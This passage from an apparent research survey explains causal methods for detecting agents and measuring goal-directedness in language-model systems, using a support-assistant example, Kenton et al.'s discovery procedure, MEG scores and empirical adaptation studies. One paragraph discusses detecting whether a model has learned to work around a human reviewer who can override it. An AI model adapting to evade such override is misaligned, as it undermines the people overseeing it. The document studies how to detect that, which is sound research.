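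The same method finds the arrows between mechanisms. If we hold $p$ at 0.75 and lower $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the tools swap roles, and so the success rates of the two calls swap too. The model's rule changes from "call tool 1" to "call tool 0", which establishes $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. If we hold $q$ at 0.9 and lower $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25, the rule changes the same way, which establishes $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. Only our interventions change the gateway's rule or the tools, so no arrows lead into $\tilde X$ or $\tilde U$.

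Whether we detect an arrow can depend on the settings at which we hold the other variables. If we had held $p$ at 0.5, the difference between the two calls would have been zero for every value of $q$. Swapping the tools would then have had no effect on the rule, and we would have missed the arrow. The procedure therefore rules out an arrow only after trying all settings of the remaining variables.

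The next stage is to label the arrows. The table shows what the retrained model does under each of the changes we need.

| Lasting change | Success if it calls tool 1 | Success if it calls tool 0 | Tool called |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Tools swapped | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gateway usually runs the wrong tool ($p$ = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gateway ignores the call and tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (tie) |
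| Gateway tosses a coin, tools swapped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (tie) |
| Half of tickets solved whichever tool runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (tie) |
| Half of tickets solved whichever tool runs, $p$ = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (tie) |

The edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is terminal. $U$ has no children to cut off, so the model's response to the swapped tools is enough to meet condition 1. When the gateway tosses a coin, the model's call has no effect, so swapping the tools no longer changes the rule. The same is true if the gateway always runs tool 1, because both calls then succeed 90% of the time before the swap and 10% after it.

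The edge $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is not terminal. When half of the tickets are solved regardless of which tool runs, $X$ no longer affects $U$, and the model stops responding to the gateway's reliability. The model adapted to the gateway only because the tool that ran affected whether the ticket was solved.

The last stage turns these labels into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Here, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected through terminal edges get the same colour, which shows that they belong to the same agent. The assistant has one such group and therefore one agent. In a system with no arrows between mechanisms, such as a simple chain of physical causes, the procedure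 finds no agents.

The output is a set of labelled variables, not a component of the system. To conclude that the language model is the agent, we also need to know that it produces $D$. We should ask what changed $\tilde D$ as well, which in this example was the owner's retraining.

The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is still informative, even though it isn't terminal. Kenton et al. discuss a similar graph in which a human can override an agent's actions before they take effect. In that graph, an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's rule means the agent adapts to being overridden. If the assistant's gateway were a human reviewer, this arrow would show whether the model had learned to work around the reviewer.

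### The assumptions and the theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram if the system really is a causal game and five assumptions hold. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, no two agents share a group, and every group has at least one decision and one utility. A decision connects to a utility if it can affect it without going through another of the agent's utilities.
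2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, after any combination of mechanism interventions.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same way.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
5. The analyst can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule from a variable's parents to its value.

The proof constructs an extreme experiment. For a decision and a utility it can affect, the analyst sets every mechanism on the path between them to copy its input, so that the utility equals the decision. In the assistant, the gateway then always obeys and tool 1 always solves the ticket, so the agent chooses 1. The analyst then inverts the last mechanism so that only tool 0 solves the ticket, and the agent must switch to 0. After the analyst cuts the decision off from its effects, all rules are equally good and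 the agent has no reason to switch. The edge is therefore terminal. Conversely, if a variable isn't a utility and the analyst has cut off everything below it, changing how it behaves can't affect any agent's utility, so no agent responds.

Of the method's assumptions, optimal choice is the most obviously false for any real AI model, but the method doesn't need it in full just to find decisions. According to Kenton's group, the procedure will still find a decision if four weaker conditions hold. The analyst must include the utility, or some variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Interventions must be available that change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions alone, however, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

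The rule about ties can lead to a wrong result. If the gateway tosses a coin, retraining gives the model no reason to prefer either call, and its choice may depend on chance. An analyst who retrained the model once before swapping the tools and once after could see it change its call, conclude that it still responded, and remove the terminal label, which would leave the assistant with no decisions. The analyst would have to retrain several times under each condition to find out that the change was random.

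Assumption 4 matters more philosophically than the others because it is close to the claim that whatever adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision, which one might have hoped to prove. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents correctly if agents are the things that adapt in this way. Someone who thinks that agency requires more, as Barandiaran and Almendros do, won't be persuaded by it.

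Kenton and colleagues consider the requirement of one connected group per agent the most restrictive, and give examples that break it. In one, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's utility. The first agent's choice doesn't directly affect its own utility, but the second agent adapts to the first one's rule. The first could therefore gain by adopting a rule that leads the second to treat it well, much as a person gains by keeping promises. The procedure doesn't detect this and mislabels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

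The same requirement affects how many agents we count in the support assistant. Suppose the owner also trained the model to choose the language of its reply, $L$, to raise a customer rating unrelated to whether the ticket is solved. One terminal edge would run from the tickets to the tool call, and another from the rating to the language. The two edges are not connected, so the procedure would report two agents, although a single model makes both choices. Kenton's group explains that if decisions are independent of each other, no experiment can show whether one agent or two made them.

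Now suppose the logs contain only a total score, the sum of the rating and a point for each solved ticket. Both decisions respond to that total, so the procedure returns one agent. The analyst can't include the total and its two parts in the same graph, because the parts determine the total by definition. In this example, at least, the number of agents is not determinate, because it depends on whether someone recorded one score or two, even when the model, training and behaviour are the same.

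### What the test costs

The full assistant has seven variables and seven mechanisms, so there are 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs to test for an arrow. For each pair, the analyst must consider every setting of the other 12 variables. If all are binary, there are 2¹² = 4,096 settings per pair, or about 745,000 comparisons in total.

The procedure can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds an effect, so the arrows that exist may take few comparisons to find, but showing that an arrow is absent takes all 4,096. The assistant has only 15 arrows: six between object-level variables, seven from the mechanisms to their variables, and two between mechanisms. Testing the remaining 167 pairs, with 300 tickets for each side of a comparison, would take about 410 million simulated tickets.

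These numbers are too low, because mechanisms are rarely binary. Even if the ticket, the note and the prompt had only two values each, there would be 16 deterministic rules for building the prompt from the ticket and the note, and a real prompt is a long text with many more possible values.

When a reader asked about the running time on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered the matter in detail. The number of pairs grows at roughly that rate, but the estimate leaves out the number of settings, which at least doubles with each added variable.

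The structure of the problem greatly reduces the number of tests needed. An engineer can often read the object-level arrows from the scaffold's code, and Kenton's group notes that faster standard algorithms exist for graphs without cycles. There are 42 ordered pairs of mechanisms. For each pair, only the other five mechanisms need to vary, because object-level interventions happen after the mechanisms have settled and can't affect them. With two settings per mechanism, that makes 42 × 32 = 1,344 comparisons. To see how the model's rule responds to every combination of the other six mechanisms, the owner would have to retrain it for 64 conditions. With all the deterministic rules the theorem requires, and only binary variables, the number rises to 4,096. Retraining a small model 64 times is feasible, but few companies would do it with a frontier model.

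An analyst who already has an influence diagram in mind can train even fewer models. Kenton's group gives a third algorithm that works in the opposite direction, from an influence diagram to the mechanism edges it implies. If $D$ is the assistant's only decision and $U$ its only utility, then exactly two mechanisms should affect the model's rule, and only one of those edges should be terminal. Seven trained models, one for each row of the table above, would be enough to check both predictions in the most informative cases. But this tests a particular hypothesis about where the agent is, so it could miss an agent the analyst hadn't thought of.

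General methods of causal discovery offer further shortcuts, but they have drawbacks. The algorithm in *DODO* (2025), which wasn't designed to find agents, intervenes on a system, compares the result with the system's resting state, and uses partial correlations to remove indirect links. This avoids searching through every setting, but comparing each intervention with a single resting state can miss an arrow that appears only under other conditions, as happened with the gateway at $p$ = 0.5. Effects are also immediate in the algorithm's simulated world, whereas a model's rule may change only after retraining.

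Kenton suggested using fewer variables. Keeping only $D$, $X$ and $U$, with their mechanisms, reduces the full search to 30 pairs and 16 settings, or 480 comparisons. He expected that merging variables would usually not affect whether the procedure finds an agent, but could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. He had no results to support this. The assistant is a partial counterexample, because the procedure no longer finds its only agent when both $D$ and $U$ are left out.

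### Objections and later work

The examples in *Discovering Agents* rely on reasoning about how each system would respond, not on data collected from running systems. Some readers doubt that the method can be applied to a physical system at all. Ryan Carey, a co-author of the 2021 work on incentives, commented under the summary by Kenton and colleagues that the idea works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But the method needs that division as an input, and Carey doubted that there is always a right one. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that fights for its queen represents what fighting will achieve. He concluded that the definition shows more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to identify them.

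Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated interactions supply a natural division, as they do for the bandit algorithm. He also accepted that a reflex passes the test only because evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different world. He was interested in a narrower class, "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves without repeating the process that created them. This class would include humans but probably not ants.

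In a composite AI system, the division between mechanism and object-level variables depends partly on how the system is engineered. A model's weights change in training and a prompt changes with every call, so it is natural to treat the weights as part of the mechanism and the prompt as an object-level variable. Memory is harder to classify. If the assistant writes "tool 1 keeps failing" in its notes and then calls tool 0, the analyst can treat the note as part of the decision rule or as an input to it. The rule has changed only if the note is part of it.

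Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues on LessWrong, objects to the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed during an interaction. A person who reflects on a surprising event can change their policy at once, and other people can anticipate this. In the graph, such a change would be an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The discovery procedure stops and reports an error if it finds such an arrow. Shorter episodes sometimes avoid the problem, but the objection is serious for systems that change their approach in the middle of a task.

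Responding to doubts about practicality, Everitt said that listing every agent in an environment is not possible, "at least not yet". He thinks the work is valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes disagreements about agents more precise. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it is less useful to an evaluator who must soon decide which part of a product to test.

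Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) revise the definition of an agent in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a proposed goal, expressed as a utility function, and ask whether a mechanism responds to every situation as it would if it were rationally pursuing that goal. A mechanism is therefore an agent only relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. The simplest standard is best response, which means choosing a rule that maximises expected utility given all the other mechanisms.

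Everything is therefore an agent for some goal, because every rule, including the rock's, maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a description makes no false predictions, but only because it predicts nothing of substance. They therefore call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Unlike the rock, the support assistant's model meets this requirement.

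The requirement seems too weak on its own. The gateway makes more errors when changes to the tools slow down its server, so its behaviour varies with the tools. Any behaviour is rational for a constant utility, so the definition counts the gateway as a non-trivial agent with a constant goal. Kenton's conditions exclude it because its errors don't depend on their consequences. Users of the newer definition would have to rule out constant utilities separately, or require that the behaviour changes because the best choice has changed.

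In other respects the 2026 version is an improvement. It treats utilities as functions of the variables, not as variables themselves. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent had its own utility node, the value of one node would fix the other's by definition, so the nodes wouldn't be logically independent. Utility functions avoid this problem because both can depend on the same variable, the number of bicycles.

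It also allows the mechanisms to settle in more than one way, whereas Kenton's group assumes a unique solution. In a standard example from game theory, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. If each responds as well as possible to the other, they may both go to the opera, both go to football, or each choose at random with a bias towards their own favourite. If an experimenter changed one mechanism and the pair moved from opera to football, the experimenter couldn't tell from that alone whether the change had caused the move or the pair had settled on another solution.

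Other researchers measure the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure it by how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises some utility, and later studies apply measures of goal-directedness to agents built on language models. Such a measure can handle a model that makes the better call only most of the time, which Kenton's assumption of optimal choice does not allow. But the analyst still has to decide whose behaviour to measure, so the measure can't by itself find the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system.

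## Applying the adaptation test to a language model and its scaffold

So far, the support assistant's owner has retrained the model after every lasting change. Many companies that build on a language model can't do that, because they pay to use a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same between calls. When something goes wrong, they change the prompt, the tools or the rest of the scaffold. An adaptation test on such a system has to identify what responds when nobody retrains the model.

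### Thermostats and frozen policies

According to Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and can't respond to a change in what its actions do, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

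A language model's input is text, which can describe what the model's actions do, whereas a thermostat's only input is the temperature. This is a reason not to give both the same verdict, even though the model's weights are as fixed as the thermostat's wiring. Kenton's group counts humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour once they learn that its consequences have changed, and natural language makes it easy to inform them. A language model can receive the same information in the same form.

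The creation process also helps less here than it did for the thermostat. The developer of a general-purpose model has probably never heard of the support assistant's two tools, and wouldn't train the model differently if the tools swapped roles. The model and its training may together be an agent with respect to outcomes that shaped the training, such as whether code passes its tests, but they don't adapt to which tool solves this company's tickets. If anything does, it must be part of the deployed system or one of the people who maintain it.

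### Three ways to swap the tools

Suppose the assistant's two tools permanently exchange success rates, so that calls to tool 1 now solve 30% of tickets instead of 70%, and calls to tool 0 solve 70%. The model's weights don't change. It calls the tool that seems more likely to succeed given the prompt, and calls tool 1 if the prompt favors neither. Its response to the swap therefore depends on how information about the swap reaches the prompt.

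If the swap is unannounced and the prompt contains no record of earlier tickets, nothing in the prompt changes, so the model keeps calling tool 1. The share of solved tickets falls to 30%.

If a developer rewrites the tool descriptions to recommend tool 0, the model calls tool 0 on the next ticket, and the share returns to 70%.

The model can also detect the swap on its own if the scaffold adds the outcomes of earlier calls to the prompt. How long this takes depends on the prior probability the model assigns to a swap. Suppose that probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A failed call to tool 1 is 7/3 times as likely if the tools have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each success divides them by 7/3. A swap becomes more likely than not once failures outnumber successes by six. Failures outnumber successes by 0.4 per ticket on average, so the model switches after an average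 of 15 tickets.

The scaffold can prevent this discovery. If it shows the model only the last five outcomes, even five failures in a row raise the probability of a swap to just 41%, so the model never switches. Whether the same weights adapt therefore depends on the scaffold.

### The verdict with and without the prompt

The verdict of Kenton's test depends on whether the graph includes the prompt, $C$.

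If it does, the mechanism for $D$ is the rule that maps prompts to tool calls. The swap leaves this rule unchanged in all three cases, because the model would still respond to any given prompt in the same way. No arrow leads into $\tilde D$, so the tool call is a chance variable, like the gateway's choice of which tool to run.

The mechanism for $C$ may change, however. When the tools change and the developer rewrites their descriptions, the way the scaffold builds prompts changes too. Suppose the developer does this only to get more tickets solved. If the model started to ignore its prompt, rewriting the descriptions would achieve nothing, so the developer wouldn't do it. The edge $\tilde U \to \tilde C$ is therefore terminal, and $C$ is a decision. The agent is the developer, who acts through the descriptions.

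A record of outcomes also makes the prompt depend on the tools, but this dependence serves no purpose. If the model ignored the record and always called tool 1, the record would still change from mostly successes to mostly failures. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the test finds no agent.

If we leave $C$ out, the mechanism for $D$ becomes the rule from tickets and notes to tool calls, including whatever the scaffold adds. This rule changes from "call tool 1" to "call tool 0" both when the developer announces the swap and when the model discovers it. If the gateway chose tools by coin toss, half of all tickets would be solved both before and after the swap, so the developer would have no reason to rewrite anything and the record would look the same. The rule would then no longer change in response to the swap, so the edge is terminal and $D$ is a decision.

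| How news of the swap reaches the prompt | Tickets solved in the end | Decision with $C$ in the graph | Decision without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 30% | None | None |
| A developer rewrites the descriptions | 70% | Prompt ($C$) | Tool called ($D$) |
| The scaffold adds earlier outcomes | 70% | None | Tool called ($D$) |

An analyst who leaves out the prompt could thus credit the model with an adaptation that the developer made. This mistake may be common, because developers make many of these adaptations. *VIGIL* (2025) argues that most agent systems cannot adapt to their own failures, and that "improvement" often means a developer editing prompt templates by intuition. The program it presents, also called VIGIL, reads another system's logs, typically covering 12 to 24 hours, and proposes changes for a person to review. If a program like this rewrote the assistant's descriptions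 without review, the test would identify the program, rather than the developer, as the agent.

Automatic descriptions can also remove the agent. Suppose the scaffold always lists the current success rate of each tool, but the prompt doesn't mention the gateway. The model would then switch to tool 0 after the swap even if the gateway had started choosing by coin toss, which would make switching useless. By Kenton's definition, the switch is a response without a purpose, so $D$ isn't a decision in either graph. If the scaffold listed the success rate of each call instead, $D$ would again be a decision when $C$ is left out, because both rates would be 50% under the coin toss.

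The case in which the model learns from earlier outcomes is harder to judge, because nobody rewrote anything. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) share Carey's worry about dividing variables into mechanisms and object-level variables. In their example of the mouse and the cheese, Kenton's method finds an agent if the modeller draws mechanism variables, but finds none if the modeller leaves them out of what is essentially the same causal model.

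Keeping the prompt in the graph rules out the model as an agent, and the same treatment would rule out the mouse, even though more detail usually makes a verdict more credible. The mouse learns where the cheese is from earlier games. If the graph included its memory of those games, its way of turning memories into moves might be just as fixed as the model's way of turning prompts into calls. The test could also rule out a person who hears that a shop has moved and walks to the new address.

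A more consistent approach is to treat whatever a candidate carries over from earlier episodes as part of its decision rule, and whatever arrives during an episode as input. The record of outcomes is then part of the rule, and the developer's new description is an input. The model together with its record then adapts to the swap, but the model alone does not. This result still depends on what counts as an episode and on whether the record belongs to the candidate or to its surroundings.

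### Experiments that change the scaffold

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Planning, structured reasoning and reflection were only extra instructions in the prompt. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Liu scored the HotpotQA answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers.

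On HotpotQA, the average score was 0.204 for combinations with tools and 0.043 for those without. Liu calculated each component's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the combinations it could join. The value was +0.177 for tool use, about 70% of the total of the absolute values, and −0.029 for planning. Over ten repetitions, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components scored 0.177. On the maths problems, tools with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone.

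These numbers measure how much each part contributes, not whether it adapts. A search program can account for most of a system's score and still work the same way whatever its results lead to. To find where adaptation happens, one would have to change what the tools do under each of the 32 scaffolds and see which systems recovered.

Liu's comparison between models is more informative. Adding the reflection prompt to tool use lowered the small model's HotpotQA score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The benefit of reflection therefore can't depend on the scaffold alone. The scaffold hardly mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores ranged from 0.395 to 0.398. Apart from the main HotpotQA comparisons on the small model, most of these results come from single runs, and the two Llama models differ in more than size.

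Some scaffolds also respond to a failure before the model receives any information about it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several examples. A plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance on reflecting on the error. In OpenAI's framework, a function that developers can rewrite turns a tool's error into a message for the model. Claude Code lets developers attach extra context after a failed call.

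A retry rule can make a system look adaptive when the model has done nothing. The rule is fixed and would keep retrying even where that did harm. *Same Error, Different Recovery* notes that blindly repeating a call can write the same data twice. An experimenter who wants to test the model should therefore switch these handlers off, or at least log both what the tool returned and what the model received. The paper's survey of documentation and source code found no inference engine (the software that runs a model) or model gateway that rewrites or annotates failed results, so any changes to those results are more likely to come from the agent framework.

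### Experiments that change the tools

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closest to swapping the assistant's tools. It tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The experimenters start from a successful run and change the environment so that something the run relied on no longer holds. They leave the instruction and the success criterion unchanged, and keep only altered tasks that a different approach can still solve. The less a model's performance falls from the original tasks to the altered ones, the better it adapts.

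When the instruction mentioned the change, performance recovered by a substantial fraction of the loss across models. That part of the loss came from missing information, since the models could respond appropriately once the prompt included it. In terms of the support assistant example, their rules from prompts to actions already covered the new situation, and the writer of the instruction had discovered the change for them. The rest of the loss suggests that knowing about a change isn't always enough to adapt to it.

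*Hell or High Water* (2025) reports failures of that second sort. When a function failed, the agent was told explicitly that it was unavailable and that it should try another. The agents still didn't reliably find a backup. Among the open models, those with 70 billion parameters did much better than smaller ones, and two otherwise similar models behaved very differently, which the paper tentatively attributes to training biases. Since the scaffold had passed on the information in the prompt, the differences must come mainly from the models. Newer models may well do better, so the result is better evidence of where adaptation can fail than of how often it fails now.

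Feedback varies in how much it leaves the model to work out. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes tests with explicit error codes, with silent failures, and with messages from the environment that declare one tool obsolete and suggest another. A model that switches tools after such a suggestion may only be following an instruction. Recovering from a silent failure is better evidence that the model itself adapts, because the model has to notice that a normal-looking result is wrong.

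*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) uses a second language model to judge the step an agent takes after each tool failure. The step counts as adaptive if the agent's reasoning acknowledges the failure and its next action is a sensible alternative. A fixed rule such as "apologise, then try the other tool" could pass every time. The score measures whether an agent does something different after a failure, but not whether it would choose differently if that alternative had worse consequences.

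Old memories could also interfere with an announcement. The support assistant's note might contain the line "tool 1 works best for this customer", which would appear in the prompt alongside a description recommending tool 0. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists this as an untested case, in which a tool changes but the stored memory and learned habits still fit the old version. Testing it would help to separate two candidates, because the model alone might adapt to a change when the model with its memory store does not.

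Any test that announces a change needs a control. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that small changes to a prompt template or tool format can alter a model's behaviour even when the task means the same. If the assistant switched tools after the tool descriptions changed, the new wording might have caused the switch, rather than the change it described. The experimenter should also reword the descriptions without changing their meaning, and count as adaptation only the switching beyond what this rewording produces.

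Asking the model what it would do if the tools swapped would be much easier than running the test, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against inferring an agent's behavior from such answers. A model asked about a hypothetical scenario receives a short text that states the relevant facts plainly, and it often chooses from a few listed options. Within a scaffold, it receives long and untidy inputs from several sources, has to infer which facts matter, and acts through tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the empirical question is open. The assistant's case calls for particular caution because the answer "I would switch to tool 0" describes what the model would do once it knew about the swap, and the scaffold might never inform it.

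### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no result, whereas MacDermott's group measures goal-directedness by degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate decision and a utility function. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

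$$\pi_\beta(d \mid c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, c])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', c])}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents how strongly the policy favours better options. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best choice every time. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$ most accurately:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(D \mid C) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

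where $n$ is the number of options. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, and logarithms to base 2 give the same quantity in bits. Their own example is a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.28 bits, and a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

Suppose the support assistant calls tool 1 on 90% of tickets, with the tools as originally built. Some value of $\beta$ predicts exactly this behaviour, so the score is 1 minus the entropy of a 90:10 choice, or 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Tool 1 actually runs on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of tickets. If we treat the tool that runs as the decision, the score is only 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits, because no goal helps to predict the gateway's random errors. The score is higher for the model's call than for the gateway's output, so it seems to offer a way of locating the agent.

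But a hard-coded script that always calls tool 1 scores the full 1 bit, nearly twice the model's score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one, however it came about. The rock that happens to fit the pipe would score well for the same reason. If the gateway chose tools by coin toss, both the script and the model would score 0, because the measure requires that a decision could influence the goal. It doesn't require that the decision would change if that influence changed.

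Repeating the measurement after an unannounced swap doesn't expose the script either. A policy that always makes the worst choice is as predictable as one that always makes the best, so the script still scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, which would change the script's score from 1 to −1.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also suggests applying MEG to a system under interventions, but leaves this to future work. The support assistant shows how this could help. Suppose the tools swap on a random half of tickets and the prompt always identifies the better one. The script then does no better than chance, and no value of $\beta$ predicts its calls better than random guessing. A model that follows the prompt on 90% of tickets keeps its MEG score.

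| System | Tool 1 always better | Better tool varies and the prompt identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model that calls the better tool on 90% of tickets | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Script that always calls tool 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this version, MEG gives the model a positive score for following a fixed rule that makes good use of its prompt. Kenton's test does not count such a rule as evidence of agency while the prompt is in the graph. Leaving the prompt out can make the model pass Kenton's test but lower its MEG score. If the graph also omits the variable for which tool is better, the model's calls look random and score 0. The two criteria disagree about the same variable in the same system because Kenton's test requires a rule that changes, whereas MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour.

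MEG also separates goals from means less well than Kenton's test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a goal only through an intermediate variable, MEG is at least as high for that variable as for the goal. The assistant scores 0.531 both for running a particular tool and for solving tickets. An experimenter can distinguish the two by cutting the link between the tool and the ticket, as the test for a terminal edge does, but MEG without interventions does not distinguish them.

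An easier goal tends to lower the score of a policy that achieves it. In a simulated 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues measured the best policy for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. Its score fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well on the larger region, so success is weaker evidence of purpose. When they instead searched for the utility function that best explained the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares and a narrower goal explained it better.

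Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so MacDermott's group warns that scoring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. Tool calls and solved tickets are better outcomes to score against. Calculating the score requires being able to try out different policies in the environment, and may take too much computation when there are many variables.

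### Measurements in language models

A low MEG score can mean that a system has little interest in the goal or that it is bad at achieving it. To separate these, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

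Here $R$ is the task score, and "best" means the best possible for a system with the same abilities. In the support assistant, random calls solve 50% of tickets and perfect calls solve 70%. A model that calls tool 1 on 90% of tickets solves 66%, so its ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 if it can identify the better tool every time. If separate tests show that it can identify the better tool only 90% of the time, 66% is the best it can do, and its ratio is 1.

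Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities by splitting larger tasks into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height as a separate task. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build with that accuracy, and compared this with the tower it actually built.

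The experiments covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

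The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the researchers suggested that goal-directedness is a property of the model. But the prompt also affects it. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when urged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of the level its abilities allowed.

The researchers let the models reason but gave them no further scaffold. A scaffold that required ten measurements per block would probably raise the whole system's score without making the model any more goal-directed. The hard-coded script also scores 1 on this measure as long as tool 1 is better. But after an unannounced swap, the script solves 30% of tickets and scores −1, a failure that uncorrected MEG does not detect.

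*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing adaptation. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move towards a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The model's moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter which moves lead to the goal but not how hard it is to reach, and they made no statistically significant difference to performance. The model's weights stayed the same, but the prompt contained the new grid, so this resembles the announced swap of the assistant's tools.

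Another of their experiments resembles the test for a terminal edge. In one type of grid, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. If the model had pursued the key only to open the door, it should have stopped pursuing it. It mostly did, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

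By Kenton's definition, a response that survives such a cut is a sign that the key matters to the model for its own sake. But it seems more likely that the model has learned from text and games that keys are usually worth having. It is hard to tell such a habit from a goal by watching behaviour in a few environments. Further interventions would help, such as making the key harmful and seeing whether the model avoids it.

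Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, even where the map was only approximate. This evidence supports treating the model as a candidate agent more directly than the behaviour of a whole system does. But it doesn't count against a larger candidate, because the model received the complete grid at every step, so a memory store would have served no purpose.

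## What a Markov blanket is and what the free-energy literature claims for it

An adaptation test shows whether a decision rule responds to its consequences, but not how much of the system belongs to the agent. For example, the support assistant's record of earlier outcomes could be part of its decision rule or an input to it. A Markov blanket concerns this boundary directly, and in principle an analyst can find one from data on how the variables vary together, without retraining a model or knowing what the system is for.

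The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for a property of variables in a graph. Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have also used it for the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. Much of the dispute about Markov blankets is over whether Pearl's definition can support this second use.

### Pearl's definition

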